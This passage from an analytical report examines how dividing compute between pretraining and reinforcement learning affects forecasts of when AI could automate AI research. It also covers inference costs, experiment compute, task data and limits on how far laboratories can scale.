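Almost none of this evidence separates the effects of pretraining compute from those of RL compute. Anthropic's improvements on the speed-up task and on choosing the next step both end with Mythos Preview, which reportedly has a new or larger base model. OpenAI's success rates cover several months in which its researchers changed models. Kirgis and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning produced better literature reviews and clearer writing but left the same basic failures. That comparison varies inference compute, so it doesn't measure what either stage of training contributed.

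Research judgement may come mainly from the breadth of pretraining. The original authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Reviewing literature and forming hypotheses both depend on wide knowledge of the field. Controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that RL can't build on a kind of problem that is almost absent from the pretraining data. Examples of good decisions about when to abandon an idea may be that rare. Speedrun contributors told METR in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and published papers usually leave such ideas out. A larger pretraining run on the same kind of text might not fix this.

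Alternatively, RL may be able to train judgement once long research tasks have usable rewards. The agents on Anthropic's safety problem explored many ideas successfully when they had a score showing which ones worked. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misuse their time because they learned from text about people, who work at a very different speed. If so, practice would correct this better than more text would. Anthropic thinks models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It also allows that more compute or data might not produce great judgement at all.

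The case for RL is stronger for managing time and following instructions, because developers can already reward both. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation when the skill is deciding which findings are worth pursuing. A developer could try rewarding agents only for findings that hold up in a larger experiment, a test that the method from Anthropic's safety project did not clearly pass. Each reward would then require both a long rollout and a larger experiment.

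## What does this imply for estimates of the compute needed to automate research?

Forecasters often estimate when AI will automate AI research by working out how much training compute that would take and when a developer will have it. Most of these estimates treat training compute as a single quantity. If a FLOP of RL improves a model by a different amount than a FLOP of pretraining, the estimate should also depend on how developers divide their compute between the two. On Ord's figures, this division matters less than the dispute about RL suggests, because developers can expand both stages together. The estimates vary much more with assumptions about how capable an automated researcher must be, which is uncertain.

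### From a threshold to a number of FLOP

Compute-based estimates usually start from the human brain. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model bases its requirement on the compute needed to train a human brain. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's median estimate for training artificial general intelligence is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Such a system could do much more than AI research.

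Better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP required. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's full report, expresses this as:

effective compute = software × physical compute

In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. The requirement would then be 10³⁵ FLOP with 2025 software, about 500 million times the rough estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.5.

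Trend-based estimates start from benchmark results instead. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff, will arrive. The project chooses the METR time horizon that such an AI would need, extrapolates the trend to that horizon, and works out how much effective compute the leading developer would have by then.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo set the threshold at an 80% horizon of one year and assumed that horizons double every four months. If the best model's 80% horizon is now two hours and a year means 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to grow 1,000-fold, which takes about ten doublings, or 40 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that software efficiency grows 5x a year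 and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate, effective compute would be about 5,000 times today's level after 40 months. The AI Futures Project's full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development and for later doublings becoming easier.

### One exchange rate for every FLOP

Both methods assume that the same increase in effective compute always produces the same increase in capability. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that it is enough on its own to predict capability. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out data supply and work that has to happen in sequence, both of which matter for RL on long tasks.

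Treating training compute as a single number that determines capability was a reasonable simplification when post-training used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, because total training compute was almost the same as pretraining compute. It is less reasonable now that RL can use as much compute as pretraining. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that this simplification "seems increasingly fraught", but its model still adds a constant number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, for each tenfold increase in training compute.

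### What one step costs

A simple calculation shows how much the exchange rate matters. Call the gain from 100 times as much pretraining one step, roughly the size of a jump between early GPT generations. On Ord's figures, the same gain takes 1,000,000 times as much RL. A tenfold increase therefore gives half a step through pretraining and a sixth of a step through RL. The calculation also assumes that:

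- gains from the two stages add up, and neither stage approaches a ceiling
- the developer has enough text for pretraining and enough tasks for RL
- software and the amount of inference compute per task stay the same
- compute in each stage that grows does so at a constant yearly rate, either 5x or Kwa's 2.6x

If compute for both stages grows tenfold, the model gains 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of a step. One step then takes 1.5 tenfold increases, or about 32 times as much compute.

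| What grows | Increase needed for one step | Years at 5x a year | Years at 2.6x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 100x | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| RL only | 1,000,000x | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| Both together | 32x | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Both together, if RL returns double | 16x | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The second row shows why Ord's figure sounds so discouraging, but a developer has little reason to expand only RL. If compute for both stages grows 5x a year, doubling the returns to RL shortens each step by about five months. Even the extreme cases are fairly close. One step would take a 100-fold increase in pretraining if extra RL did nothing, and a tenfold increase in both, or 1.4 years, if extra RL worked as well as pretraining.

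Expanding RL also saves less time than the first and third rows suggest. If pretraining and RL start with equal compute, a 100-fold increase in pretraining alone raises the total only about 50-fold. If total compute grows 5x a year, that takes 2.4 years, compared with 2.1 years for expanding both.

The first assumption could be wrong in either direction. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, more pretraining made RL improve the model faster, which would mean a step takes less than 32x the compute. But their smallest model also showed signs of a ceiling on how much RL could improve it, which would mean a step takes more.

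### The low base made RL look better than it is

The table does not include the gain developers got from starting with very little RL. Raising RL from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute is two tenfold increases, so it gives a third of a step while only doubling total compute. Pretraining alone would need 4.6 times as much compute for the same gain. With compute growing 5x a year, starting with so little RL therefore saved developers about six months.

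A developer gets most of the advantage of scaling RL instead of pretraining by the time RL compute reaches 10% of pretraining compute. Raising it from 1% to 10% gives a sixth of a step for 9% more total compute. Going from 10% to 100% gives another sixth, but total compute grows 1.8-fold, only a little less than the 2.2-fold increase in pretraining that would have the same effect.

The saving is also less certain when measured in money rather than compute. A FLOP of RL could cost more than about four times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, in which case pretraining would have been the cheaper way to get the same gain.

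A developer can make this change only once, so a forecaster who measures the exchange rate during the change will expect progress to be too cheap afterwards:

| How compute grows | Growth in total compute | Gain | Total growth for one step at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only, with negligible RL | 10x | 1/2 step | 100x |
| RL only, from 1% to 100% of pretraining | 2x | 1/3 step | 8x |
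| Both together | 10x | 2/3 step | 32x |
| RL only, from 100% to 1,000% of pretraining | 5.5x | 1/6 step | 28,000x |

Suppose automated research is two steps away. A forecaster using the rate from the second row would expect it to take 60 times as much total compute, or 2.5 years if compute grows 5x a year. If both stages have to grow together from now on, that forecast is too low, and it would take 1,000 times as much compute, or 4.3 years. A forecaster using the old pretraining rate would overestimate the requirement at 10,000 times as much.

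The same gain can also be mistaken for software progress. Forethought's report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts every source of progress except additional compute as software, including fine-tuning and techniques like o1's. On Ord's figures, the millionfold growth in RL by late 2025 gave a whole step while at most doubling total compute, whereas pretraining would have needed a 100-fold increase. The difference would look like a 50-fold improvement in software, or more than two years of progress at the 5x a year that Kwa assumes.

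The real distortion is probably smaller, because the first RL runs used so little compute that a rule fitted to larger runs may not apply to them. Kwa says his parameter values are basically educated guesses, so it is unclear how much of this gain his 5x includes. But extrapolations from software progress between 2024 and 2026 should allow for some of it not recurring.

### How many steps remain?

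Kwa's note models the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate as an S-curve in effective compute. In this model, moving from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on how quickly new capability turns into automation. Moving from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much, or 1.5 to 4.2 successive hundredfold increases.

If compute for both stages grows 5x a year and software doesn't improve, 1.5 steps take 3.2 years and 4.2 steps take nine. If RL returns double, they take 2.6 and 7.2 years. Doubling the returns to RL therefore shortens the wait by about a fifth, while the uncertainty in the number of steps makes almost a threefold difference.

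This distance is poorly defined. Kwa doesn't distinguish research judgement from software engineering, although AI agents have been much worse at judgement than at engineering in tests of open-ended research. The Automated Coder milestone covers only coding, and the AI Futures Project models research judgement as a separate skill. If RL on coding tasks mainly improves engineering, a developer could reach that milestone and still need people to choose and interpret experiments.

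### Compute to run the researchers

An estimate in training FLOP covers the compute needed to create an automated researcher but not the compute needed to run it. A developer can train the model once and then copy it any number of times, but every hour of work the model does takes more inference compute.

The two are partly interchangeable. *GATE* uses this formula:

C_total = C_training × i^(1/m)

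Here i is the increase in inference compute per task, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. With m = 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP becomes as capable as one trained on 10³¹ FLOP when it is given 100 times as much inference. Ord's figures imply m = 1.5, so 100 times as much inference has the same effect as 22 times as much training, or two thirds of a step.

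A developer could therefore automate a research task well before its training compute reached the estimated requirement. If the compute used in both training stages grows 5x a year, two thirds of a step takes about 17 months. But the early version would cost 100 times as much to run.

Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents on an open safety problem gives a rough idea of what automated research would cost. The agents used $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of work, or about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, running 10,000 agents around the clock for a year would cost about $2 billion and provide as many hours of work as about 44,000 full-time staff. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The 10,000 agents would take about 4% of that budget. If each agent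 needed 100 times as much compute, all 10,000 would cost about $200 billion, and even 1,000 would take about 40% of OpenAI's budget.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the agents worked on small experiments and better models may be more expensive per token. But the most advanced automated researchers will probably be scarce at first if they depend on very long reasoning. They will also need chips that could otherwise serve customers. In an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference compute.

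Extra inference can also replace only a limited amount of training. According to *GATE*, most individual techniques can trade at most one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combinations rarely trade more than a few. Some tasks are too hard for a model until it has had more training.

How a developer reaches a given capability also affects how much compute the system takes to run. Much of RL's gain in early reasoning models came with longer answers. If this continues, an AI researcher improved through more RL may take more compute to run than one improved through more pretraining, even when the two score the same. However, a larger base model also uses more compute per token.

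### Compute for their experiments

Even free automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In Kwa's model, research output is:

R = (L / (1 − s))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, s is the share of tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. People do only the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of tasks has the same effect as having ten times as many researchers. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69, which gives:

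| Change | Research output |
| --- | --- |
| Automate 90% of tasks | 1.6x |
| Automate 99% of tasks | 2.6x |
| Ten times as much compute | 4.9x |

In this model, automating 99% of the tasks increases research output less than a tenfold increase in compute does. Kwa still predicts a huge rise in output by 2035, but growth in compute and staff accounts for part of it. In his simulations where automation arrives by about 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today.

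The exponents are guesses, and automated researchers may find ways to learn the same things with less compute. The AI Futures Project expects some shift in this direction, but in its model, further automation of coding matters less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

Research on RL may be especially hard to do with little compute. Khatri and colleagues found that some settings with a higher performance ceiling look worse early in training, so short experiments can lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe. A better recipe also brings no benefit until the developer trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, and the model then forecast somewhat slower progress after automation.

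An estimate that counts only final training runs can leave out most of a developer's spending on research compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on all its research compute as on its final training runs. MiniMax's ratio was about four. Denain and Wu point out that a company that copies a known recipe should need fewer experiments than the one that discovered it. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and two companies are too few to draw a conclusion. Denain and Wu add that experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower than the ratio in spending.

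The higher ratio is the better guide for the first company to automate research, because that company has nobody to copy. If the final run requires 10²⁷ FLOP, the company might therefore have to use ten times that much compute before it has an automated researcher.

### Enough tasks for the larger run

The 32-fold increase applies to RL as well as pretraining, and a developer needs more tasks to use the extra RL compute. The run in the earlier example has 24,667 coding tasks and about 1,000 attempts at each. If the number of attempts per task and their length stay the same, 32 times as much RL compute would require about 780,000 tasks. At $5,000 each, they would cost $3.9 billion. Meta's 3,000 engineers, making one good task a week each, would take about five years to build them, more than twice as long as compute would take to grow 32-fold at 5x a year.

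Each longer task uses more compute, so the developer needs fewer of them. If attempts become ten times as long, 78,000 tasks would be enough, and Meta's engineers could make them in about six months at the same rate. But longer tasks take more work to build.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes his forecasts later partly because of data. The group's model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks data could be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes, but guesses that modelling it would make the predicted date of automation somewhat later, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

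Developers can concentrate on the tasks that matter for research. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that companies will build training environments mainly in fields with quick feedback, such as software engineering, and could end up with AI systems that are expert AI researchers but have hardly improved at anything else. This is only a guess, but if it is right, automating research would take less compute than reaching general intelligence.

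### Reasons to expect longer or shorter timelines

Ord argues that timelines should be longer because RL can no longer be scaled up cheaply and pretraining has stalled, which leaves longer reasoning as the main way to use more compute. Ord adds that extra inference gives a model more time to solve a problem, while more training makes it more intelligent.

Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the claim about pretraining, because one step takes only a 32-fold increase in compute if pretraining and reinforcement learning both keep growing. Since he wrote, developers have moved to new or larger base models, including the one for Grok 4.7. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. The rumour is weak evidence, but the new base models suggest that developers still expect gains from pretraining.

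Better RL recipes are one reason to expect shorter timelines, but on the figures above they save only about five months per step. Software progress that improves both pretraining and RL would save more. *GATE* cites studies that found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, which is equivalent to software improving 1.7x to 2.5x a year. If this rate applies equally to both stages, a step takes 1.4 to 1.6 years instead of 2.1. At Kwa's rate of 5x a year, it takes 1.1 years.

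Falling prices would mainly help with running automated researchers. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, an automated researcher that needs 100 times more inference compute than is affordable today would become affordable in two to three years.

Forecasters who published in 2026 mostly treat RL as one of several things that developers have scaled. METR's note lists pretraining, RL from human feedback, RL for agents, and inference. Kwa argues that even one or two more such methods could keep progress going. He uses "hitting a wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and developers find neither a new architecture nor anything else worth scaling. His argument allows for diminishing returns from RL, as long as something replaces it. Neither his formula nor the AI Futures Project's has a separate exchange rate for RL.

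In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the part of the speed-up beyond 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20x speed-up. On those estimates, the part beyond 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

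All three methods give similar arrival dates, which the group takes as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is much weaker evidence about RL, because time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue all rose with the same models, during the years when RL was growing from a low base. If that growth meant progress took unusually little compute, forecasts based on all three trends would be too optimistic.

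### How much room do laboratories have?

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only until the developer uses most of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their combined share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

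If compute grows 4x a year, it multiplies by about 1,000 in five years. If training runs grow at the same rate and pretraining and reinforcement learning expand together, that is enough for two steps on Ord's figures. A developer that now spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could also triple that share. This would add about a third of a step, once, and leave less compute for experiments.

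Two steps would cover only the lower part of the range of 1.5 to 4.2 steps that Kwa's parameters imply. Software progress at the rates cited in *GATE* would raise the total to about three steps. At Kwa's rate of 5x a year, the total would be 4.3 steps, enough to cover the whole range. Whether developers automate research before they run out of room to scale therefore depends more on software progress than on whether RL returns double.

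After that, their growth would have to slow to the whole industry's rate. At 3x a year, one step takes 3.1 years without software progress. Epoch AI calculates that keeping growth at 4x would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If investment stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, but more slowly each year. Epoch AI says chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If growth eventually fell to that rate, a step would take about 13 years.
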